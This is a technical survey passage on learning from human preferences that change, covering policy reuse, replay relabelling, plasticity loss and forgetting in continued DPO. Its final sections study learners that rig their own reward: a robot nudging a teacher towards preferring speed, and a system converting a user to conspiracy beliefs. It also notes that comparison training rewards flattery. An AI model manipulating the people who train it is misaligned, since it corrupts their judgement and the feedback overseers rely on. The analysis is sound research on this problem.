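Suppose the robot has to carry dishes across a hall and then load them into a cupboard. Rushing earns 8 for speed and 1 for gentleness in the hall, then 3 and 1 at the cupboard. Taking care earns 1 and 6 in the hall, then 2 and 3 at the cupboard. Fast rushes both times and Gentle takes care both times. Ignoring discounting, these are the robot's predictions in the hall:

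| Action in the hall | Policy afterwards | Speed | Gentleness | New B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | Fast | 11 | 2 | 7.4 |
| Rush | Gentle | 10 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Take care | Fast | 4 | 7 | 5.2 |
| Take care | Gentle | 3 | 9 | 5.4 |

The highest value is 7.6, so the robot rushes. At the cupboard it decides again, and since rushing is now worth 2.2 and taking care 2.4, it takes care. Without any new training, B gets 7.6, more than either stored policy would give. With B's old weights, the same calculation would make the robot take care both times, as Gentle does.

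Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as good as the best stored policy from every state, apart from a penalty for prediction errors:

Q(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ),

where ε is the largest error in any predicted value. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 allows a shortfall of 2.0, which is as large as the gap between Fast and Gentle for the new B. With γ = 0.99, the same error allows a shortfall of 20. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) points out that the guarantee doesn't require successor features. Their contribution is speed, since the agent would otherwise have to re-evaluate every stored policy whenever the weights changed.

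The combined policy is also a kind of weight-conditioned policy. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy* (2022) uses the set of stored policies to define it as a function of the state and the weights.

In the first experiment, an agent moved through four rooms, picking up or avoiding three types of object on its way to a goal. The value of each type changed every 20,000 steps, for a total of 250 tasks. Agents with successor features earned more than twice the average return of another method that reused old policies, which in turn earned about twice as much as ordinary learning. Versions that had to learn the features from data collected in the first 20 tasks reached good performance sooner than the version with the correct features, perhaps because the learned features gave a signal in more situations.

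In the second experiment, a simulated arm trained on four target positions and also improved at reaching eight others. However, its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the eight test targets only changed the weights on familiar features and were not new objectives.

The agents in both experiments had an easier job than a robot with human teachers. In the four rooms, the agent saw a numerical reward at every step and could estimate the new weights by ordinary regression. The arm received a description of its current target. B provides only comparisons, so the robot's estimates of both the weights and the features would be less accurate, and those errors enter the guarantee through ε.

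### Interpolating between networks

A cheaper idea is to train one network for each teacher and then mix their parameters:

θ = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B.

Here θ_A and θ_B are the two networks' weights, and λ is B's share. Raising λ from 0 to 1 should gradually shift the behaviour from what A wants to what B wants. *Rewarded soups* (2023) reports that this works for large fine-tuned models on several tasks and yields Pareto-optimal trade-offs without further training.

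Adikari and colleagues tried it on MO-Cheetah. They trained one policy on each scripted teacher's learned reward, starting both from the same initial parameters, and then tested five mixtures.

| B's share (λ) | Teacher A's return | Teacher B's return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,332 ± 549 | 1,485 ± 360 |
| 0.4 | 1,029 ± 42 | 636 ± 28 |
| 0.5 | 820 ± 65 | 498 ± 44 |
| 0.6 | 896 ± 180 | 546 ± 119 |
| 0.8 | 2,428 ± 299 | 1,548 ± 195 |

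At the midpoint, both teachers' returns were about two thirds lower than with the mixtures nearer either end. These returns imply that the midpoint mixture earned only about 1,460 points for speed, compared with 4,025 at λ = 0.2, so it had largely lost the ability to run.

Interpolation can fail like this because different parameters can produce the same behaviour. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b returns the input unchanged when a = b = 1, and also when a = b = −1. Averaging the parameters of these two networks gives a = b = 0, which always outputs zero. Averaging works better when both networks start from a = b = 1 and training changes them only slightly. If training moves (a, b) to (1.1, 1.0) in one network and (1.0, 1.2) in the other, they multiply the input by 1.10 and 1.20. Their average, (1.05, 1.10), multiplies it by 1.155, close to the midpoint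 of 1.15.

Fine-tuned language models resemble the second case. Both start from a model that already has most of the required skills, and fine-tuning usually changes its parameters only slightly. The cheetah policies also shared a starting point, but they still had to learn to run, so they could end up with incompatible parameters. Adikari and colleagues suggest this explanation tentatively, and their experiment doesn't test it. A direct test would first train one policy to run, then fine-tune two copies of it, one for each teacher.

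### Choosing a policy from people's reactions

All these methods need new weights from somewhere. Asking B more questions is one source. Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, propose another, in which the agent adjusts its choice of policy by watching how people react:

1. Train a set of policies that covers the preferences people are likely to have.
2. Start with a default policy, or with the one that suited this user last time.
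3. After each task, observe the user's reaction, such as a facial expression or a sigh.
4. Use the context to work out which objective caused the reaction, and estimate how the user's weights should change.
5. Switch to a policy that fits the new weights.

For step 4, they give an example of an update for each objective i:

Δᵢ = αᵢ × ζ × (observed scoreᵢ − ideal scoreᵢ) − τᵢ.

ζ is the strength of the reaction, negative if the user is unhappy, αᵢ sets the step size and τᵢ is a threshold. Suppose the robot uses Fast and B winces, so that ζ = −1.5. Gentleness was 2 and B's ideal is 9. With α = 0.02 and τ = 0.01, B's weight on gentleness rises by 0.02 × (−1.5) × (2 − 9) − 0.01 = 0.20. If speed was already ideal, its weight falls by 0.01.

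That last change shows a problem with the formula. It subtracts τ even when there is no reaction, so the weights can move without evidence. A true threshold would ignore small changes and leave large ones unchanged. The formula also requires an ideal score for each user on each objective, which the robot would have to learn first.

In step 5, the agent can switch directly to the best policy or move to the next one along the Pareto front. Moving one policy at a time looks steadier to the user and requires less searching, but it is slow after a large change. If the right policy is three places away, the agent reaches it only after B has been unhappy three times.

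The proposal suits a household where A and B take turns, because the robot can save each person's preferred policy and load it again.

Harland and colleagues report no experiments. The navigation study and LEMUR provide some evidence that an agent can have a range of behaviours available, but neither tests whether a robot can tell from a wince what went wrong. B might be wincing at something unrelated, such as a phone call. Harland and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on detecting this accurately, and that it can correct a mistake only after the user has suffered from it. They therefore suggest combining it with predictions of what users want and explanations of each change.

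### When the stored behaviour runs out

Switching becomes less reliable as the new weights move away from those used in training. For successor features, Barreto and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance + ε),

where the distance is between the new weights and the nearest ones with a stored policy, and φ_max is the greatest length of a feature vector. If the robot has policies for A and the old B, the nearest weights to the new B's are A's, at a distance of 0.28. With φ_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and perfect predictions, the bound allows a shortfall of 5.7, although no policy could earn more than 7.2 in total. To guarantee a shortfall below 0.5, the robot would need a stored policy within 0.025 of the new weights. Actual losses may be much smaller, but the bound offers little reassurance unless the stored policies are close together.

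A weight-conditioned network accepts any weights as input, but it may not behave sensibly with weights outside the range it trained on. The agents in the four-room experiment trained with both positive and negative weights, whereas LEMUR and the navigation robot used only weights of zero or more. If B started to dislike speed for its own sake, neither would have trained with the negative speed weight needed to represent that. Compromises between teachers can also leave gaps when there are more objectives than teachers. With two teachers and three objectives, the compromises cover only the line between the two teachers' weights.

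To handle a new objective such as quiet, the robot also needs to know how each policy scores on it. It can work this out if it recorded sound during its earlier tasks. Suppose the quietness scores are 1 for Fast, 4 for Gentle and 8 for Middle, and B now weights speed at 0.3, gentleness at 0.2 and quiet at 0.5. The utilities are 4.2, 4.7 and 7.0, so Middle is best. But Middle was not the best under any weighting of speed and gentleness alone, so a learner that stored only policies that were best under some weighting would have discarded it.

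If the robot recorded nothing about noise, it has to run its policies again and collect feedback on them. Even then, all the policies may be loud, because the robot never trained to be quiet. The navigation robot has a similar limit. De Heuvel and colleagues note that the user can change how strongly it imitates the demonstrated route, but replacing the route requires retraining.

*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) compares tasks by the largest difference between their rewards in any situation. This measure also applies to new objectives. If noise can change B's reward by up to 0.5 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, it can change the value of a stored policy by up to 5, so old predictions may be of little use for the new task.

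Adding objectives in advance reduces this risk but requires more training. The robot would need 11 policies to cover every combination of weights in steps of 0.1 for two objectives, 66 for three, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten. A weight-conditioned network doesn't have to store a separate policy for each combination, but it still has to learn how behaviour should vary across them. Interpolation is appealing where it works because it would need only ten networks for ten objectives.

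Barreto and colleagues suggest two ways to limit storage. The first is to add a policy only when the new weights are further than some threshold from all the stored ones. If the threshold is 0.2 and B's weight on speed rises by 0.01 a week from 0.2 to 0.6, the robot adds two policies in 40 weeks. The second is to overwrite the stored policy whose weights are nearest the new ones once the memory is full. This is reasonable for one person whose preferences change, but risky with several teachers. If the robot has room for two policies and B's weights jump to 0.6 and 0.4, the nearest policy is A's, and the robot would overwrite it even though A still needs it.

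## What goes stale when the reward changes during training?

If no stored policy suits B's new weights, the robot has to keep training. It starts with stored rewards, value estimates and a network that all date from B's old preferences, and each goes stale in a different way.

### One stored step

The replay buffer holds the robot's past experience. Each entry records a state, an action, the reward that the reward model predicted and the next state. PEBBLE and LEMUR both train on these entries repeatedly with an algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC). Its critic estimates the value of each action, and its actor learns to choose actions with high values. Leaving out a bonus for random behaviour, the critic moves its estimate for an action towards

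target = r + γ × V(next state),

where r is the stored reward and V is the critic's own estimate of what the next state is worth.

Suppose the robot carries dishes across the hall and then loads the cupboard, with the same scores as before and γ = 0.9. Under B's old weights, rushing in the hall earned 2.4 and taking care earned 5.0. The cupboard stage was worth 2.8, so the value of rushing was 2.4 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 4.92 and the value of taking care was 7.52. Under the new weights, rushing earns 5.2, taking care earns 3.0 and the cupboard stage is worth 2.4. The correct values are now 7.36 for rushing and 5.16 for taking care.

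If the replay buffer keeps the old rewards, training on it will reproduce the old values. As new experience arrives, the critic averages its rewards with the old ones. It values rushing above taking care only when about 54% of the entries for both actions have new rewards. In a full buffer of a million steps, where each new step replaces the oldest, that would take about 540,000 steps.

Relabelling replaces the stored 2.4 with 5.2 immediately, but the critic's estimate for the cupboard stage is still 2.8. The first target for rushing is therefore 5.2 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 7.72, which is too high. The table shows how the estimates change if each round of training moves every estimate halfway to its target.

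| Round | Cupboard stage | Rushing in the hall | Taking care in the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.80 | 4.92 | 7.52 |
| 1 | 2.60 | 6.32 | 6.52 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 6.93 | 5.93 |
| 3 | 2.45 | 7.19 | 5.59 |
| Correct values | 2.40 | 7.36 | 5.16 |

The robot starts to prefer rushing after the second round. Longer tasks take more rounds, because each estimate depends on the one after it. In a task with no fixed end and γ = 0.99, a round that updates every estimate may remove only 1% of the largest error, so halving that error can take 69 rounds. SAC also calculates the next state's value with a delayed copy of the critic, which slows the correction further.

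### Relabelling the buffer

The 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues mostly avoided stale rewards by using algorithms that learn from recent behaviour and then discard it. These algorithms work well with a changing reward but need much more experience. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) kept the old experience and recomputed every stored reward whenever the reward model changed. With 1,400 comparisons from a scripted teacher, its agents matched agents trained on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks. This relabelling substantially improved performance in a test with a four-legged robot. Later methods have kept the technique, including *PRIMT* (2025), which gets part of its feedback from foundation models.

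Relabelling takes little computation. *SURF* (2022), which builds on PEBBLE, uses a three-layer reward network with 256 hidden units. A network of about that size needs on the order of 100,000 multiplications per step, so relabelling a million steps should take seconds on a modern graphics card. Image-based reward networks take more computation, and LEMUR needs a separate pass for each teacher.

But any error in the reward model carries over into the new labels. Suppose the learner fits B's old and new answers together and estimates B's weight on speed as 0.3 instead of 0.6. Relabelling then gives rushing a reward of 3.1 and taking care 4.5, so the robot continues to take care. The learner therefore has to discount or remove B's outdated comparisons before relabelling.

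### LEMUR without relabelling, and MORAL with frozen rewards

Adikari and colleagues removed parts of LEMUR one at a time on MO-Cheetah. Removing the shared buffer, which lets all six policies learn from one another's experience, hurt performance most. Removing relabelling while keeping the shared buffer caused only a modest drop.

The small effect of relabelling probably doesn't carry over to a teacher whose preferences change. LEMUR's scripted teachers kept the same weights throughout, so the old rewards were rougher estimates of the same preferences. PEBBLE's test has the same limitation, because the reward model changed but the teacher did not. In the robot example, by contrast, keeping the old reward of 2.4 instead of updating it to 5.2 reverses the choice between rushing and taking care.

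MORAL's performance on MO-Hopper may have declined mid-training because it overoptimised frozen rewards, but MORAL also differs from LEMUR in learning from demonstrations and training a single policy. Freezing LEMUR's reward models partway through training would test this more directly. The decline isn't evidence about outdated preferences, because the teachers' preferences stayed the same. The 2017 Pong experiment is better evidence against freezing, since it varied only the timing of the learner's questions.

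### Trying things again

Relabelling can correct the reward for rushing only if the buffer contains examples of rushing. A robot that has been careful for months may have none left in its buffer. SAC chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(value/α), where the temperature α controls how random its choices are. With the old values and α = 0.5, the robot would rush on only about one in 180 trips across the hall.

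Raising α to 2 would make it rush in about one trip in five. If B hadn't changed, each rush would lose 2.6 in value, or about 0.5 per trip on average. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy prove that no fixed rate of exploration achieves low regret both when preferences are stable and when they shift.

The PEARL method explores more when its predictions fail, but it caps its uncertainty in any direction at the level it had before seeing any data.

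Their results also suggest that exploration is most useful for users who care most about helpfulness, factuality or fluency. After simulated changes in preference, the model's errors on these qualities were largest for those users. The model had learned all three qualities before the change, and the pattern persisted as training continued. They found no such pattern for creativity or values.

PEBBLE and LEMUR explore broadly only at the start of training. In LEMUR's ablation, skipping this phase sped up early learning but lowered final returns. Early exploration could also help after a preference change, because relabelling makes the old experience useful again as long as it is still in the buffer.

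### When the network learns less well

A network that has trained for a long time may learn new things poorly, even with correct rewards and varied experience. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Dohare and colleagues found in 2024 that standard deep networks lost all plasticity within a few million training updates on continual-learning tasks.

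The survey describes three mechanisms. The first is dead neurons. Many networks use neurons that output max(0, z). If z becomes negative for every input, the neuron's output and gradient are both zero, so ordinary training can't revive it. The second is parameter growth, which reduces the relative effect of an update of a given size. An update of 0.01 changes a parameter of 0.1 by 10% but a parameter of 10 by only 0.1%. The third is a loss of independent features, which leaves the network with fewer distinct signals to combine.

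An earlier explanation was primacy bias, in which an agent overfits to its first experiences. Suppose an agent adds one entry to its buffer at each step and trains on one random entry from everything stored so far. After 100,000 steps, it will have trained on the entry from step 100 about 6.9 times on average, and on the entry from step 50,000 only about 0.7 times.

*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that research on plasticity loss has moved from explanations based on early overfitting towards measurable causes such as dead neurons. According to *AltNet* (2025), the precise cause is still unknown. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which changing data and changing value targets shrink the gradients and reduce the number of independent directions in which the network can learn. It proposes a method for restoring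 the gradients in agents that use a replay buffer, and reports improvements across several algorithms and environments.

A more drastic remedy is to reset part of the network to new random values and retrain it from the buffer. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes resetting the last few layers periodically and finds that the benefit depends strongly on the interval between resets. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that even a single reset sometimes helps.

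The main drawback is a temporary loss of skill. *AltNet* notes that full resets cause sharp drops in performance, which would be a serious problem for a robot carrying glasses. One alternative keeps several networks and resets one at a time, which requires extra memory and computation. Another, continual backpropagation, replaces only neurons that contribute almost nothing. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) recommends raising the effective learning rate again, though larger updates could disturb skills the robot still needs.

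If the robot resets its critic, it also has to relabel the old rewards, or the new critic will learn B's old preferences again. It's unclear how often a robot would need a reset after a single preference change, since most of this research uses programmed rewards instead of teachers.

### When an old preference returns

If B wants gentleness on weekdays and speed at weekends, the learner should stop using the weekday comparisons on Saturday but not delete them. Keeping them takes little storage. LEMUR's 3,900 comparisons per teacher, each with two 50-step clips, would take up about 31 megabytes at 20 numbers per step.

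The learner also has to recognise when an old preference has returned. Suppose it has stored a weekday and a weekend reward model for B, and on Monday it considers them equally likely. With β = 1, the weekday model gives B a 98% chance of choosing Gentle over Fast, while the weekend model gives 12%. Two votes for Gentle raise the probability of the weekday preferences from 50% to 98.5%. Recognising old preferences this way is much quicker than learning them again, but it works only if the returning preference is close to one the learner has stored.

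The policy may still need practice. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) studied an agent that learns to predict its environment, including the rewards, over a sequence of tasks. With replay of old experience, the reward predictor retained 99%, 106% and 101% of its ability to recognise success on an early task in three runs, although the policy had forgotten how to do the task. Without replay, later training completely overwrote the agent's representations. Keeping old experience could therefore let a robot practise gentle behaviour again without asking B more questions.

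### Continued preference training in language models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, so there are no stored rewards to relabel. The model holds what it learned from earlier comparisons in its parameters, which later training can overwrite. *Repeated post-training is not Self-improving* (2026) points out that in a chain of DPO stages, the previous model is both the starting point and the reference. *φ-DPO* (2026) presents this reference as protection against forgetting, because it discourages the new model from moving far from the old one.

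But the protection applies mainly to the current data. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in reinforcement learning for vision-language models, the usual penalty limits changes in behaviour on the current task, whereas forgetting comes from changes on earlier tasks. For example, a penalty calculated on laundry questions may not prevent the model from giving different answers about dishes. The paper's alternative targets changes in behaviour on earlier tasks without replaying their data, and it consistently reduced forgetting at three model sizes.

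*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after two stages of DPO. The table shows how often the trained model favoured the chosen response more strongly than the original model did. The original model would score 50%.

| Dataset | First objective | Second objective | First objective's score after stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
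| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following | Honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |
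| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction-following | 82.4% | 84.1% |

Performance on the first objective fell by 5.6 to 10.7 percentage points in five of the eight cases. The UltraFeedback results are weak evidence about conflicting preferences, because training on instruction-following alone had already raised the honesty score to 84.3%. Averages can also hide losses. When helpfulness training came before harmlessness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin nearly doubled, even though the model did worse on more of the individual comparisons.

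Bhandari and colleagues found that the updates for the second objective were nearly at right angles to those for the first, with cosines between −0.007 and 0.028. They conclude that direct opposition between the objectives is probably not the main cause of forgetting, but call this evidence suggestive. Random directions among 84 million trainable parameters would typically have a cosine within about 0.0001 of zero, so a small but consistent opposition could still matter. The experiments used a single random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown.

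Some measured forgetting may be easy to reverse. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes research that distinguishes lost knowledge from "spurious forgetting", in which the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task. Freezing the network's bottom layers largely prevented spurious forgetting.

### Replaying and protecting earlier preferences

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, combine three ways to preserve earlier preferences:

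1. After each task, the learner adds a random 20% of its comparisons to a fixed-size buffer and mixes them into later training.
2. It multiplies each comparison's loss by (1 − p)², where p is the model's probability for the correct answer. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.9, so training concentrates on comparisons the model hasn't learned well.
3. After training on a task, it removes the smaller components of the parameter change and halves the part that overlaps with changes from earlier tasks.

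For example, if earlier training changed the model along the direction (1, 0) and the new change is (0.6, 0.8), the learner applies (0.3, 0.8).

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a sequence of six tasks covering helpfulness, harmlessness, instruction-following and truthfulness. A language model judged the responses. In the table, backward transfer is the average change in each earlier task's score between the end of training on that task and the end of the sequence.

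| Method | Backward transfer | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Training on one task after another | −9.2 | 39.7 |
| Replay | −6.7 | 49.1 |
| L2P, which learns separate prompts | +3.3 | 34.0 |
| LifeAlign | +1.3 | 57.4 |
| Training on all tasks together | – | 57.0 |

L2P had the best backward transfer but the worst final score, so a method can avoid forgetting without performing well. Most of LifeAlign's improvement over replay came from the third step. Adding that step alone raised backward transfer from −7.0 to about zero, while adding the second step alone raised it to −4.5. The result varied between models. With Mistral-7B, LifeAlign still lost 1.7 points on earlier tasks.

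### Remembering A while forgetting B's old preferences

LifeAlign is designed to preserve every preference it has learned, which suits A but not B, whose preference has changed. If learning B's old preference moved one parameter by +1, reversing it requires a change of −1. LifeAlign will apply only −0.5 if that −1 lies entirely along an earlier direction of change. Replayed comparisons from before B's change would also pull the model back towards the old preference.

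A full reset discards too much, including what the robot learned from A. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that after a sudden change, it isn't clear which old parameters or data an agent should preserve. With several teachers, knowing which teacher each reward belongs to helps decide what to keep. In LEMUR's buffer, the entry for rushing would contain rewards of 6.6 for A and 2.4 for B. After B's change, relabelling should replace B's reward with 5.2 and leave A's unchanged.

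This separation is harder in a language model that learns all its preferences in the same parameters. The learner can still replay A's comparisons while archiving B's outdated ones, provided each answer is labeled with who gave it and when. Tests of forgetting need the same labels, because lower accuracy on B's old comparisons may mean that the model has adapted correctly, while lower accuracy on A's means that it has lost something A still wants.

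## What if the learner can change what its teachers want?

The methods for following drift assume that B's preferences change for reasons unrelated to the robot. But if B gets used to speed because the robot works fast, a robot that aims for high scores from B over a long period could earn higher scores by changing B's preferences than by satisfying the ones B started with.

Suppose B's weights stay the same for ten fast tasks and then move entirely to speed. In each of those tasks, B gets 3.8 from Fast instead of 7.8 from Gentle, so the robot loses 40 points in total. Afterwards B values Fast at 11, 3.2 more than B originally valued Gentle. The robot makes up its loss within 13 more tasks and gains from then on. By B's original weights, every fast task is still 4.0 points worse than a gentle one.

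The robot has an incentive to change B's future answers when its training objective includes the scores that B will give later. If it instead optimises its current reward model as though that model will never change, it gains nothing by doing so. It could still change B by accident, and B's new answers would then reinforce the behaviour that caused the change. Here the learner influences the teacher, which is the reverse of the problem with teachers who misreport.

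### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. It describes a learning process as a rule that gives each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h), where h is everything the agent has done and observed. The agent tries to score well on whichever function it ends up with.

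Each policy π leads to some average reward function:

average = Σ_h P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R.

The process is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy, whatever has happened so far. Otherwise, the agent can shift the average by acting differently, and the process is riggable.

Uninfluenceable learning meets a stricter condition. Facts about the environment determine the right reward function, and the history only provides evidence about those facts. If μ stands for a possible environment, then

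P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out, but not what there is to find out.

In Armstrong and colleagues' main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. Banking is easier, so the banker function pays 10 and the doctor function pays 1. What the child expects the parents to say decides which kind of process this is:

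- If the parents certainly agree, but the child doesn't know on which career, the process is uninfluenceable. Either parent reveals the same fact.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The odds are even whomever the child asks, but when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the career.
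- If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the process is riggable. The child picks a career by picking a parent.

Now suppose that asking the mother costs one point, whichever career turns out to be right.

| Action | Score by the banker function | Score by the doctor function | Function adopted | Score the agent counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
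| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

The agent asks the mother because that scores 9 rather than 1, even though asking the father is better by both reward functions. It accepts a guaranteed loss because its action also changes how it will measure success.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. They also prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions would make the sacrifice optimal.

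Unriggable processes can still go wrong. In another of their examples, a coin decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the two reward functions without swapping sides. Each function still has a 50% chance of being chosen, so the process is unriggable. But the program would make the swap, because it would then be rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

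A learner that chooses which of several teachers to ask is like the child. A's favourite policy gives A a utility of 9.2, and B's gives B 7.8, so a robot that adopts the utility of whoever answers should ask A and avoid B. The selection methods of Barnett, Freedman and their colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all teachers share one fixed reward and that each answer is only evidence about it.

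### Asking what the teacher would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy in which the agent pursues the reward function it would have learned under a fixed default policy, regardless of what it actually does. In their example, people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward is written on a note in an envelope in an hour's time, so the agent can write the note itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the reward the note would have contained had they never switched the agent on, it gains nothing by forging the note.

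The idea was tested in a small grid world with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each turn subtracted 0.1 points from the score. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer was correct by definition.

| What the parents will say | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Its own estimate of its score | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
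|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Ask the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, not known in advance | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent wastes four turns asking a question whose answer it can already predict. In the second row, it avoids the question because either parent's answer would make the money worthless. Until it asks, it gives each reward function half weight, so the money is worth 5 to it.

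The remedy has drawbacks. The agent has to predict what the teacher would have said if the agent had behaved differently, which was easy in the grid world but would be hard in a household. The choice of default policy also determines whose answer counts. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been the correct one. If the household robot's default is to stay switched off, it can follow changes in preferences that it didn't cause. But once it has changed B's preferences, it will serve the ones B would have had without ever meeting it.

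Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking. This is awkward for interactive learning, which is meant to let people correct the system as they go.

Ordinary updating on evidence doesn't avoid the problem by itself. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, points out that designers still have to specify how facts about the world relate to facts about preferences. If the rule is "B wants whatever B says next month", a robot can follow it perfectly and still spend the month trying to influence what B will say.

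*On Preference Manipulation in Reward Learning Processes* suggests that a model predict how the system's output would shift someone's preferences, and that a person then judge the predicted shift without seeing the output. This protects the judge from the same influence, but the check is only as reliable as the prediction. It also lengthens training and may be impractical for systems that interact with people constantly.

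### A model with several selves

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a Dynamic Reward MDP by adding a set Θ of cognitive states. A cognitive state θ covers everything about the person that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each has its own reward function R_θ. The transition function

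T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability of the next state s′ and the next cognitive state θ′ together, so the model includes the effect of the system's actions on the person. Different selves can also judge the same step, even one at which they were not present.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories makes him believe them, and doing nothing returns him to his original state.

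| Who judges | Do nothing | Show the content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | +100 |

Suppose Bob judges each step by the preferences he has at that time. Over ten steps, showing the content every time earns −100 on the first step and +100 on each of the other nine, for a total of 800. Doing nothing earns 100. Over two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so converting Bob gives a higher total only if the system plans at least three steps ahead.

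Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for people with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the best average score after the change is higher than the best without it, a long enough planning horizon makes the change worthwhile. The household robot example meets this condition because the best average score is 11 after the change and 7.8 without it.

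Planning only a short way ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. For example, clickbait raises a user's engagement immediately but damages their trust later. A system that plans one step ahead will always show it, while one with a longer horizon can learn that the lost trust outweighs the early engagement.

### Eight notions of alignment

Designers who use the model must say whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possibilities, and the table shows each one applied to Bob over ten steps, starting from his original state.

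| Notion | Whose judgement counts | What the system does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | Converts him | Changing people can make them easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end, for every step | Converts him | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start, for every step | Nothing | If Bob starts out converted, it keeps him that way |
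| Natural shifts | Bob's as it would have developed without the system | Nothing | It can't help people develop further than they would alone |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's at each step, but the system may not alter how he changes | Nothing | It may rule out almost every action |
| Myopic | Bob's at this step, ignoring all later ones | Nothing | It permits clickbait |
| Privileged | That of one self, chosen by the designers | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to decide which self is right |
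| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob's | Nothing | Inaction may be the only option left |

ParetoUD requires a policy to score at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function. It also requires that no other policy that meets this condition be better for one self without being worse for another.

Standard training of language models on human comparisons is close to the final-reward notion. Annotators judge a response after reading it, so training rewards responses that win them over by flattery or by hiding information.

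Optimizing for a person's initial reward may change the person as a side effect, although it looks like the safest choice because the system gains nothing by changing later judgements, which it ignores. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. An assistant that serves this initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he rates every step at −10 once he is a poet.

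### Testing the argument

Carroll and colleagues conclude that every notion either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious. Their examples show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. The results also depend on the numbers chosen. If Bob valued the content at 10 instead of 100 after being converted, converting him would never be worthwhile under real-time reward, however far ahead the system planned.

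In a second example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100. Exercise would energise her, and energised Diana rates nudges at +100, even those given when she is tired. The rewards and transitions are the same as Bob's, but many people would side with energised Diana but with the original Bob. A rule that depends only on rewards and transitions has to treat the two cases alike, so it will get one of them wrong.

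The numbers leave out how the change came about. It matters, for example, whether Diana hired the trainer and whether she can switch it off. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller description might separate the cases, although collecting everything relevant would be difficult. They also suggest letting people rate the change itself, which their model doesn't allow. The argument is therefore convincing against any rule based on reward functions alone, but less so against rules that also depend on how the system influences people.

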